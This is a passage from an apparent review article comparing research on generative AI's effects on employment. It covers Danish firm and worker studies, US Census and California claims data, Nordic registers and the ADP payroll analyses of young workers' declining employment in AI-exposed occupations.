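Adopters were about 6% below their trend after two years and about 11% below it by late 2025, relative to non-adopters. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, which were about 15% below trend, while larger adopters stayed close to trend. Among the smaller firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the gap appeared at firms with middling or weaker growth.

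The decline came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell by about a quarter relative to trend, and the average age of staff rose. Young, university-educated workers were affected more than others. At adopters, employment was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below trend in other occupations. Large adopters also shifted employment towards less exposed occupations, although their total headcount stayed on trend.

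Wages did not respond. In *Prompting Change*, a June 2026 presentation of an earlier version, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) attributed this partly to the method. In a competitive market, firms that adopt AI pay the same as other firms for the same kind of worker, so a comparison between firms cannot detect a change in the market wage.

The size of the estimate depends on the method. In the June version, the shortfall after two years was 8%, or about 14% after the team reweighted non-adopters to resemble adopters more closely. When the team repeated the September analysis with annual balance-sheet data, which most adoption studies use, the interval ran from about −8% to +5%, so a researcher with only that data could have reported no effect.

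Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. They point out that a firm may choose both to use AI and to hire less as parts of a single strategy. For instance, a firm that wants to cut costs might freeze recruitment and buy chatbot subscriptions at the same time, and it might have frozen recruitment even without the chatbots.

### Why the national figures have barely moved

The adopters that fell behind are small firms, and they employ too few people to affect the Danish total. Industries more exposed to AI have lost employment relative to others, a pattern Bonin and colleagues call the industry exposure gradient, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of it. The other three quarters arise because these industries contain more shrinking firms, whether or not those firms use AI. For example, if an exposed industry were 8 percentage points further below its trend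 than an unexposed one, about 2 of those points would come from adopters doing worse than their industry peers.

The one-quarter figure could overstate AI's share of the decline, because some adopters would have hired less anyway, or understate it, because the comparison misses any effect of AI on non-adopters, which is the missing intercept again.

In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Krogstrup took the steady national total as a sign that people whom adopters would have hired had found jobs elsewhere. That is plausible in a strong labour market, but the team has not reported following those people, and it could not easily do so because nobody knows who they are. ynet reports that the bank expects no material effect on the national figures before the end of 2028, although some groups could see pockets of unemployment.

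### Where the two studies part

Neither study found an effect on wages or a wave of layoffs at adopters, and Bonin and colleagues at the central bank found no fall in total employment at large adopters. Their findings differ on hiring, especially of young people. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged AI use hired the same mix of people as before, while Bonin and colleagues found that small adopters hired many fewer young graduates.

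| | Worker survey | Firm survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports adoption | Workers, about their own use and their employer's policy | Firms, in an official survey of IT use |
| What counts as adoption by an employer | Encouraging chatbot use, as of late 2024 | First reported use of AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces in the same occupation that do not encourage use | Firms in the same industry that report no AI use |
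| Earlier trends | Visible in monthly estimates; subtracted for adopters as a group in yearly averages | Subtracted firm by firm, using 2021–2022 |
| Last data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Employers covered | Workplaces with staff in 11 exposed occupations, including public ones | Firms with at least ten employees (June version) |
| Employment at adopters | Hours within 2% of the comparison group | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |

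The most obvious explanation, the firm study's later end date, accounts for only part of the gap. Adopters in that study were already 6% below trend by January 2025, almost exactly when the worker study ends.

The timing of adoption probably matters more than whether workers or firms report it. Workers may misunderstand company policy, but colleagues at the same workplace mostly gave the same answer, and the results held when colleagues' reports replaced workers' own. The worker survey, however, classified employers by their policy in late 2024, so a workplace that began encouraging chatbots that summer counts as an adopter for the whole period after ChatGPT's release. Including these late adopters dilutes any effect that takes time to develop, whereas the firm survey isolates the early adopters.

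The two studies also use different comparison groups, and both include AI users. Nearly half of the workers at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use used chatbots anyway, and many employees of firms that reported no AI use presumably did too. In both studies, this would make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

Firm size could account for much of the disagreement. If the effect exists only at firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, a sample with many teachers, bank staff and other employees of large organisations would show little of it. This remains a guess, because Humlum and Vestergaard's main text breaks down employment results by occupation and employer initiative but not by firm size. Pulito and colleagues found that larger Danish firms were more likely to adopt AI, while the worker survey found no link between firm size and whether employers encouraged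 chatbot use. Encouraging chatbot use requires little investment, so the employers that do so may differ from those that report using AI in an official survey.

The riskiest step in the central bank's study is projecting each firm's trend from 2021 and 2022, because many employers hired unusually fast as the economy reopened after the pandemic. Suppose adopters grew by 5% a year in those two years and non-adopters by 2%, and that both then grew by 2% a year. A simple comparison of the two groups would show no gap opening after November 2022. But adopters would fall below their own projected trend by about 3 points a year, or 6 points after two years, even if the only change was the end of a hiring boom.

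Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same industry removes any boom that lifted both groups equally. The estimate could still be biased if the firms that hired most eagerly in 2021 and 2022 were also the first to try AI. The estimated gap widened roughly in a straight line from 2023 onwards, which fits gradual adoption, but a trend line that is too steep would produce the same pattern. Adopters and non-adopters tracked their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is weak evidence against such bias, because a line fitted to 2021 and 2022 will lie close to the data for those years anyway.

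The adopters' trends would have to be too steep by 3 to 4 points a year, relative to non-adopters', to explain the whole gap. That is a large error, and the concentration in exposed occupations fits an effect of AI. But pandemic hiring was also heavy in some of the same office and software jobs. The results are fairly good evidence that small, early adopters slowed their hiring, but weaker evidence about how much of the slowdown was due to AI.

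Most of these explanations for the disagreement are inferred from the two designs and were not offered by either team. Bonin and colleagues explain why they chose early adopters and monthly data, and they report the difference by firm size, but they don't present these points as a reply to the Danish worker study. Their warning about noisy balance-sheet data does not apply to that study, which used the same monthly register.

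Neither team appears to have responded to the other. The current version of the worker study dates from March 2026, six months before the central bank's paper. The June presentation by Bonin and colleagues lists the worker study among related work but doesn't discuss why the results differ. According to B.T.'s *Analyse* (2026), the bank said that nobody, in Denmark or abroad, had previously been able to identify such patterns at firm level in the same way. The qualifier "in the same way" is needed because the worker study had already linked workplaces' AI policies to the register.

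Researchers should be able to resolve part of the disagreement with existing data, because Statistics Denmark handles both surveys and both link to the same register. They could split the worker survey's employers at 100 full-time equivalents, or re-estimate the central bank's trends on the years before the pandemic, and see whether the two results move closer together.

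## What do administrative records in the United States and other countries show?

Outside Denmark, researchers with administrative records usually do not know who uses AI, so they sort jobs by exposure score. This requires occupation data, which Nordic registers contain but most US records lack.

Every Norwegian employer files a monthly report on each employee that includes a four-digit occupation code. US states collect quarterly wage records to run unemployment insurance, and the US Census Bureau turns these into the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), public tables that count jobs, hires and separations by age group, industry and state. The tables don't break jobs down by occupation, so a researcher can look up how many 22-to-24-year-olds work in insurance in Ohio, but not how many of them are claims clerks.

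### Scoring industries instead of occupations

The usual solution is to score each industry by its mix of occupations. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) averaged the Eloundou scores of each industry's occupations, weighted by employment, and treated the top fifth of industries as exposed.

Averaging makes an effect on occupations look smaller. Suppose that exposed occupations employ 50% of young workers in exposed industries and 20% in other industries. If AI cuts employment in those occupations by 20% everywhere and affects no other jobs, young employment falls by 10% in exposed industries and by 4% elsewhere:

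gap between industries = (0.5 − 0.2) × 20% = 6 percentage points

An occupation-level effect of 20% therefore appears as a gap of 6 points. Industry scores also misclassify people. A receptionist at a software company counts as exposed, while a programmer at a supermarket chain does not. If software companies stop hiring for a reason unrelated to AI, the drop in receptionist hiring also adds to the gap.

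### Hiring of 22-to-24-year-olds

The main study of this kind is a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026), *You're (not) Hired*. It ranks each combination of industry and state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12%, after regression adjustment, in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, to mid-2025. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

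The main cause was a fall in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the number of young employees had shrunk. If a firm's young workforce falls from 100 to 80 and its annual hires fall from 30 to 24, its hiring rate stays at 30%. When Meng and Chen approximated Tucker's calculation, the number of new hires who stayed to the end of the quarter had fallen by about 18% relative to other industries, but the hiring rate had fallen by only 6%.

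Tucker also ran a triple difference, which compares young workers with older ones in the same industries as well as exposed industries with others. This removes any shock that hits all ages in an industry equally. In some of these estimates, trends in employment, hiring and separations appear to have shifted around the start of the pandemic, so part of the 12% could reflect an earlier change. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons. Job gains for young workers and hires to replace people who had left still changed sharply when ChatGPT came out, relative to older workers in the same industries.

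An immediate break is hard to attribute to AI, since few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within three months of its release, though they may have paused hiring in anticipation. Tucker also estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative employment decline, or about 3 of the 12 points.

The fall is also suspiciously large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% gap for young workers in 2025 when comparing occupations, and averaging across occupations should make an industry-level gap much smaller. With the invented shares above, a 12-point gap between industries would require a 40% fall in exposed occupations. The true shares may differ more between industries than the invented ones do, but a gap this large probably includes some shocks to whole industries.

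### Comparing the fall with past recessions

Meng and Chen extended the QWI comparison to the end of 2025, with the year to September 2022 as the baseline. Their triple difference covers 21 states and uses log points, which are close to percentages for small changes:

(young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other)

= (−14.3 − 8.2) − (2.3 − 6.9) ≈ −18 log points, or about −16%

The older group is aged 35 to 44. Young employment grew in other industries and shrank in exposed ones.

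They then repeated the calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths. The triple differences were −17 and −19 log points, almost the same as the recent one, so young workers in these industries had fared about as badly before generative AI. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, however, whereas recently their employment rose slightly or stayed flat. The recent gap is also far outside the range of about −8 to +8 log points for periods without a recession. Something unusual happened to young workers after 2022, but this comparison cannot identify what it was.

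Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure labels at random among all industries and obtained a gap as large as the real one only 0.2% of the time. When they shuffled labels only within broad sectors, such as finance or information, this happened 12% of the time, which makes it hard to separate AI exposure from whatever else happened to those sectors. However, Tucker found the link between exposure and weaker hiring in most sectors, which counts somewhat against a purely sectoral explanation.

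Their work also makes it less clear that reduced hiring caused the decline. Someone who starts a job in April and leaves in May counts as both a hire and a separation, but not as an employee at the end of the quarter. When such short jobs are excluded, as in Tucker's measure, reduced hiring accounts for 15 log points of the relative decline and separations for 9. When they are included, hiring accounts for 5 and separations for 19. The total is about 24 log points either way, and other factors, such as people ageing into and out of the groups, offset about 6.

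### Benefit claims in California

California's unemployment insurance records include each claimant's last occupation, which claimants choose from a list. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched these occupations to AI exposure scores and found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Occupations in the top quarter of Eloundou scores accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but Hyman and colleagues do not consider the rise statistically significant.

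Claims did rise for some groups. Monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area. But these claims peaked in 2023, when technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic, and AI use kept growing after that. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants had also begun to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues argue that pandemic-era factors explain the initial jump more easily than the elevated claims of 2025 and 2026, but they do not attribute either to AI.

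To check whether claims would reveal AI layoffs, the team looked at six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. Claims from their staff jumped in the week of the planned layoffs, mostly from highly exposed occupations, and about 58% of those laid off filed within ten weeks. The test shows that mass layoffs appear quickly in claims, but not that AI caused these layoffs, because claims would have jumped after a mass layoff for any reason.

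The records also miss the people Tucker found to be most affected. People who have never been hired cannot claim for a lost job, and many young workers have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits. The California data can therefore show no statewide surge even while young people struggle to find a first job. The records leave out the self-employed and people who quickly find new work, too. The latest monthly update of the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows that seasonally adjusted claims from highly exposed occupations averaged about 49,800 a month in the three months to October 2026, down 1.3% from the previous reading.

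### Total employment by industry and state

In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) reached a much more positive result using the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which counts nearly all US jobs by industry and place but does not break them down by age or occupation. In an article on their findings, they report that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI raised employment by 3.9% and output by about 10% by 2024, though the working paper's abstract gives 7% for output. Employment rose where AI needs human collaboration, but where AI can work alone, they found no significant effect on employment and a slight fall in total wages.

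If output rises by 10% and employment by 3.9%, each unit of output takes about 5.5% less labour. Assuming the estimates reflect AI, demand grows fast enough to more than replace the work saved.

The timing makes that assumption doubtful. The gains began in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and Johnston and Makridis attribute them to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, and Jasper, which writes marketing text. Those tools had few users in 2021. Office work also spread to new places that year, after the pandemic lockdowns, which could have contributed to the gains in the same state industries.

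Johnston and Makridis compared the same industry across states with different mixes of occupations, such as the oil industry in Texas and in Oklahoma, and removed every change common to an industry nationwide. Their estimate therefore leaves out any job losses that AI caused evenly across an industry. A positive estimate means that an industry did better in states where its work was more exposed to AI, but it does not show that exposed industries gained jobs overall. Employment could also have fallen among 22-to-24-year-olds, who hold only a small share of jobs.

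### Registers in Finland, Sweden and Norway

Nordic registers avoid the averaging problem, and they also cover firms that open and close, which studies of a fixed set of firms leave out. Four studies have applied exposure scores to them:

- Finland: Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the main analyses of the US payroll study.
- Sweden: Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, did much the same with a different score.
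- Norway: Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, built a monthly dashboard, and Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, made a separate estimate.

| Study | Workers and last data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Private-sector employees in Finland, September 2025 | Five exposure groups, overall and within firms | No lasting gap at any age |
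| Lodefalk and colleagues | All employees in Sweden, June 2025 | Most exposed quarter of occupations with less exposed ones at the same employer | Ages 22–25 down 5.5%; over-50s up 1.3% |
| Hernæs and Kostøl | Private-sector employees in Norway aged 21–60, February 2026 | Most exposed fifth of occupations with least exposed fifth | All ages: up 0.1% in the most exposed, 0.3% in the least. Young workers: no clear gap |
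| Facius and Iacono | Norwegian register data, March 2025 | Exposed workers with a weighted comparison group | Small, statistically insignificant decline for young workers |

Only the Swedish study found a clear fall. It compares occupations within the same employer in the same month, so a company that cuts all its hiring equally has no effect on the estimate. The study uses the Engberg score, which predicted AI adoption among Danish firms. Two of the researchers, Lodefalk and Engberg, helped create the score.

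The 5.5% estimate is for the first half of 2025. The average for the whole period after ChatGPT's release is only 1.0%, and the gaps between exposed and less exposed occupations were about as large before the release. For young workers, though, the earlier trend ran in the opposite direction, so extending it would make the later fall look bigger. When the team treated July 2022 as the date AI arrived, the estimates stayed flat through 2023 and then fell sharply in 2024 and 2025. That gradual timing fits the spread of AI at work better than the immediate break in Tucker's US data does. The team also notes that Swedish employment protection gives firms a reason to cut junior staff first, whatever the cause of the cuts.

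In Finland, young workers did slightly worse than older ones after 2022, but the gap was about the same in occupations with high and low exposure. Within firms, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose slightly, if anything. In 2025, 37% of employed people in Finland reported using generative AI at work. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that stricter employment protection than in the United States may have slowed adjustment, but note that Denmark has weak protection and the Danish worker survey found no effect either. They plot their estimates but give no upper limit on the decline, so it is hard to tell whether the estimates rule out a fall as large as Sweden's.

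Hernæs and Kostøl's results depended on which occupations they compared. They found signs of a decline among young Norwegians in some highly exposed occupations, including software development. When they ranked all occupations by exposure and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth, the estimate for young workers was close to zero, though imprecise. A study of a few selected occupations could therefore find a large decline that is absent from exposed occupations as a whole.

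Facius and Iacono tested their estimate by moving the starting date to before ChatGPT's release. The apparent effect was then larger for most age groups than with the true date. An effect of AI should be larger after AI arrives, so they conclude that at least part of the decline reflects older trends. Hernæs and Kostøl report that a third Norwegian study, by Vatne and colleagues, did find that unemployment rose more between 2022 and 2025 in occupations with more Claude use.

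The evidence from larger European countries is thinner. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite a study by Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt that found no meaningful displacement on average in Germany, but a higher risk for workers without deep expertise. In France, according to Meng and Chen, Palladino and colleagues found that young workers in highly exposed jobs were hired less often but were also less likely to have a permanent contract end. Employment can stay steady when hiring and contract endings both fall, so the French result alone does not establish that exposed jobs are disappearing.

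## What do the records of a large US payroll company show?

Unlike the Nordic registers, US wage records do not include each worker's occupation. The closest American substitute comes from a private company, ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. ADP runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers, about one in six in the country, and its files contain those workers' job titles, ages, base pay and employers.

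Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University first published results from these files in August 2025 and issued major revisions in November 2025 and August 2026. The 19% figure comes from the latest version, which has data through June 2026.

### Who is in the sample

Firms regularly join and leave ADP. If a bank with 5,000 staff became a client, ADP's headcount would rise by 5,000 even though nobody had found a job. The researchers therefore keep only firms with pay records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which economists call a balanced sample. Within those firms they count full-time employees under 70, which gives 3.5 to 5 million people a month.

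The payroll records cover enough workers for researchers to follow narrow groups. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month, while the Current Population Survey had 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

Job titles are the weakest part of the data. ADP's research team assigns more than 7,000 standardised titles to occupation codes, but about 30% of workers have no title. The November version dropped those workers. The August 2026 version uses their most recent earlier occupation code or, if there is none, the next later one.

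The rule for filling in missing occupation codes affects the size of the decline. By June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 8% below its November 2022 level with no filling, 7% below with earlier codes only, and 12% below with both earlier and later codes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the filling rule does not drive their findings. Employment falls in all three cases, but the fall is 4 to 5 percentage points larger under their preferred rule, which uses both.

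A worker with no earlier job code can be assigned a later one in 2022 but not in June 2026, because the data contain no later month. The 2022 baseline therefore includes people whose job titles were recorded late, while the final months leave some of them out. This particularly affects new hires, who have no earlier code to use and many of whom are young. This is an inference from the method, not a result in the paper. The effect would probably lower the latest figures for every exposure group, so it should distort the fall in each group more than the gap between groups.

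The sample also differs from the US workforce. It has more manufacturing and wholesale firms, fewer shops, restaurants and hotels, and very few firms with fewer than ten employees. It heavily over-represents exposed occupations. Among women aged 22 to 25, 66% work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with 38% in the Current Population Survey. For men of that age, the shares are 51% and 31%.

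Outsiders cannot check the raw data. ADP provides the data under an agreement, supports the Stanford lab financially and may review papers to prevent disclosure of confidential information. It also hides the firms' identities from the researchers, so they cannot tell which firms use AI.

### The gap between young workers

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence against economy-wide job displacement.

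The result for 22-to-25-year-olds is very different. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure follows from those two numbers:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

For every 100 young workers in AI-exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If the group had grown at the same rate as its less exposed peers, there would have been 110. The actual number was 19% lower than that, but employment in exposed occupations did not itself fall by 19%.

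About half of the shortfall is an actual decline, and the rest is growth that did not happen. Employment across the whole age group fell by only about 2%, because growth elsewhere offset most of the loss.

That growth is an imperfect benchmark, because anyone who moves from an exposed occupation to a less exposed one lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second, which widens the gap. The payroll records show little change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, but switching rates don't capture people who never entered an exposed occupation, such as a graduate who became a nursing assistant instead of an accounts clerk.

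Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The researchers also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using the smaller set of firms that ADP has served since January 2018. Employment growth in the most exposed fifth was 18 percentage points lower for 22-to-25-year-olds and 5 points lower for 26-to-30-year-olds, though the 5-point gap could be due to chance. For every age group over 30, growth in the two fifths differed by about 3 points or less. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the gap for 26-to-30-year-olds was 7 points and statistically significant, so the decline may extend into the late twenties.

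Comparing young workers with older ones helps rule out a fall in demand for accounting as a whole, which should also have reduced the number of 45-year-old accountants. The comparison is less useful for ruling out a general slowdown in hiring, which hurts young people most whatever its cause.

### Fewer hires

The researchers count a hire when a person appears on a firm's payroll who was not on it the month before, and a separation when a person disappears from it. They divide each twelve-month total by the group's headcount a year earlier.

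Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of AI exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure. A wave of layoffs in the exposed jobs would have raised separations there. A gap in hiring rates between the two groups of jobs did open after 2022.

Reduced hiring shrinks a young age group especially quickly, because people soon grow out of it. A company that hires 100 people aged 22 each year and keeps them all has 400 employees aged 22 to 25. If it cuts its intake to 80, that number falls by 20 a year and reaches 320 after four years, while the number of 45-year-olds is unaffected. As the smaller intakes age, a gap could open among 26-to-30-year-olds even if hiring fell no further.

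A slowdown unrelated to AI could also widen the gap. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and the number of young people in them depends more on recent hiring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, though the younger group is small and its employment is volatile. They also caution that hiring and separations affect each other, since a firm has fewer posts to fill when fewer staff quit.

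Controls for interest rates and remote work barely change the gap for young workers, while a control for education roughly halves it.

### Automating use, complementary use and pay

The team's most direct evidence about how AI affects employment comes from separating automating and complementary uses of Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the share of automating use was one standard deviation higher, holding complementary and total use constant. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and less than 2 points for workers over 30. In occupations with a higher share of complementary use, employment grew slightly faster for workers over 40, with no clear difference for the youngest.

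The automating result is firmer than the complementary one. It was almost as large when the researchers replaced the March 2025 usage data with three later releases. The complementary result depends more on which occupations are in the top group. In the March 2025 data, that group included general maintenance and repair workers and registered nurses, and demand for both probably has little to do with chatbots. The examples in the later releases include chief executives and marketing managers, who fit the "complementary" label better.

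Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their labour force, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least use. This fits an effect of AI, but the states with the most use may also have more technology and professional firms, which had other reasons to cut hiring after the pandemic. Leaving out technology firms nationally reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 19 to 17 points, so technology firms account for only a small part of the national gap.

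The researchers also had an LLM rate how much 7,514 job titles rely on codified knowledge, which people learn from books and courses, and on tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and faster for older workers in jobs that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. This would make sense if AI substitutes for what new graduates know and supports what experienced workers know. But the codified result is not significant once the researchers control for the share of college graduates in an occupation. The LLM's instructions also listed law and programming as codified and negotiation as tacit, so its ratings partly repeat the researchers' own classification.

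Pay hardly responded. After adjusting for inflation, the researchers found little difference in base salary trends by age or exposure. An average could hide a change, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with longer-serving and better-paid staff. They therefore looked at two groups separately:

- People who stayed in the same firm had slightly slower pay growth in exposed jobs, at all ages.
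- Young new hires had starting pay with no obvious relation to exposure, while starting pay for older new hires rose a little faster in exposed jobs.

The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are largest in the highly paid occupations most exposed to AI. A software company could have cut bonuses, and the records would not show it. Employers may also be slow to change salaries, or AI may raise pay for some workers and lower it for others.

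### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The headline figure was 13% in August 2025, 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026. The first two figures measure something different from the third, so the rise of three points per version doesn't necessarily mean a steady worsening.

The 13% and 16% come from regressions that compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth within the same firm. The regressions include a separate term for every firm in every month, which removes any change that affects all of a firm's young workers equally. An invented example with two firms shows how much this can matter.

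| | Exposed young workers | Less exposed young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm, before and after | 100 → 80 | 10 → 8 |
| Warehouse firm, before and after | 10 → 11 | 100 → 110 |
| Both firms | 110 → 91 | 110 → 118 |

The simple calculation gives a shortfall of 23% (1 − 0.827/1.073). The within-firm estimate is zero, because each firm changed both groups by the same percentage. Zero is the better answer if the software firm shrank because borrowing became expensive, but if it shrank because AI allowed it to do the same work with fewer people in both groups, the within-firm estimate misses a real effect of AI.

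The within-firm method also uses only firms that have young workers in every exposure group, so it excludes a law firm with only office staff, for example.

In the November version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a decline of 15 log points, or about 14%. The 16% figure instead matches the less exposed group's growth relative to the more exposed group (e^0.15 ≈ 1.16).

In their February note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) described the within-firm decline as growing, with no sign of reversal. The August 2026 revision made that description harder to support. The table gives the within-firm estimates for 22-to-25-year-olds, in log points relative to the least exposed fifth. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero.

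| Version and firms | Last data | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, stricter size rule | July 2025 | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, same size rule | June 2026 | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026, minimal size rule | June 2026 | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

Under the team's original method, the headline estimate for the most exposed fifth would have dropped from 13% to about 5% and would no longer have been statistically significant. Between the two versions, the team improved the conversion from ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and began filling in missing codes. It also added eleven months of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data handling. The extra data is unlikely to have halved the estimate, though, because the simple gap widened over those months.

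The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, which supports the finding of a within-firm decline but weakens the case that AI caused it. If exposure scores measure how much AI threatens a job, the most exposed fifth should have fallen further than the second. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers, while the second includes shipping clerks, hotel desk clerks and many kinds of manager.

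The current headline measure combines the two groups, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer it because it "requires no modeling choices". It does require other choices, such as where to draw the line between exposed and less exposed occupations and how to fill in missing job titles. On this measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far the pattern applies beyond the sample. The gap is also much larger in the payroll records than in the American Community Survey.

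### The monthly dashboard

Since June 2026, the Stanford lab and ADP's research arm have published these figures on a public website, the Canaries Dashboard. It shows employment by age and exposure, by type of Claude use, and in four example occupations: software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides. Visitors can download results by occupation. At launch, the sample consisted of 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with an occupation code in November 2022.

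The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) dashboard reports growth per year, which is easy to confuse with the 19%. From November 2022 to April 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. Over those 41 months, the rates compound to a fall of 12% and a rise of 7%, which leaves the most exposed group about 18% behind the least exposed. For workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

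The update of 21 October 2026 breaks down the results by gender. Among workers aged 22 to 25, 44% of women and 32% of men are in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in those occupations has been shrinking by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference between women and men to the occupations they hold.

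In the most recent year, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. Because young women's employment also fell in jobs that AI hardly affects, the gap between exposure groups understates how much it fell overall.

The dashboard does not control for other causes, and the lab describes it as a measure of correlation. It is separate from ADP's better-known National Employment Report, although the Stanford lab helps to produce both. In that report, ADP (2026) reported that private-sector employment rose by 38,000 in August. The report uses more comprehensive payroll data and is meant to cover the whole private sector, while the dashboard covers only workers with a known occupation at long-standing ADP clients.

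The dashboard's sample contains firms with five years of continuous records, and this window moves forward every month. By late 2027, the window will begin after November 2022, so the dashboard will lose its baseline from before ChatGPT. The lab plans to expand and reweight the sample, which could solve this problem.

### What a sample of surviving firms leaves out

The balanced sample includes only firms with unbroken records, so it selects firms that survived, and surviving firms tend to grow faster. Total employment in this sample rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% in official payroll statistics. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the ADP sample, employment fell by 3.7%. Much of that fall could reflect clients who moved to another payroll company, so the 3.7% figure is not a better estimate of the change in national employment.

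Some of the 4% growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations may come from a sample that favors successful firms, which weakens it as evidence against broad displacement. Official statistics, which count nearly everyone, also show national employment rising.

The selection could bias the gap between young workers in either direction. If a translation agency closes because its customers switch to chatbots, all its jobs disappear from the sample, including those it had in 2021, so the loss never appears. If young programmers instead find work at start-ups, the sample shows a decline at established firms but misses the new jobs at any firm founded after January 2021.

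The researchers found a similar pattern of exposure and age when they included all of ADP's clients, so the selection of firms alone does not explain the gap. Even that wider sample includes few of the smallest firms. In the Danish central bank's study, the entire shortfall at AI adopters came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents. If American employers behave similarly, a sample weighted towards large firms would understate the decline, but it would overstate the decline if young people are now finding work at small American start-ups instead.

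## What do household surveys show, and how small a job loss could they detect?

The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, includes people whom payroll files leave out, such as the self-employed and those without a job. Administrative records can show whether a person works, but as Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* points out, only a survey can show whether someone without work is looking for it. CPS data are also public, so anyone can repeat an analysis. The survey's main drawback is its small sample.

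### How the survey works

The Census Bureau runs the Current Population Survey (CPS) for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and its interviewers try to reach about 60,000 households each month. According to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, a household has eight interviews over 16 months, the first usually in person and most of the others by telephone. It takes part for four months, drops out for eight, and returns for the same four calendar months a year later.

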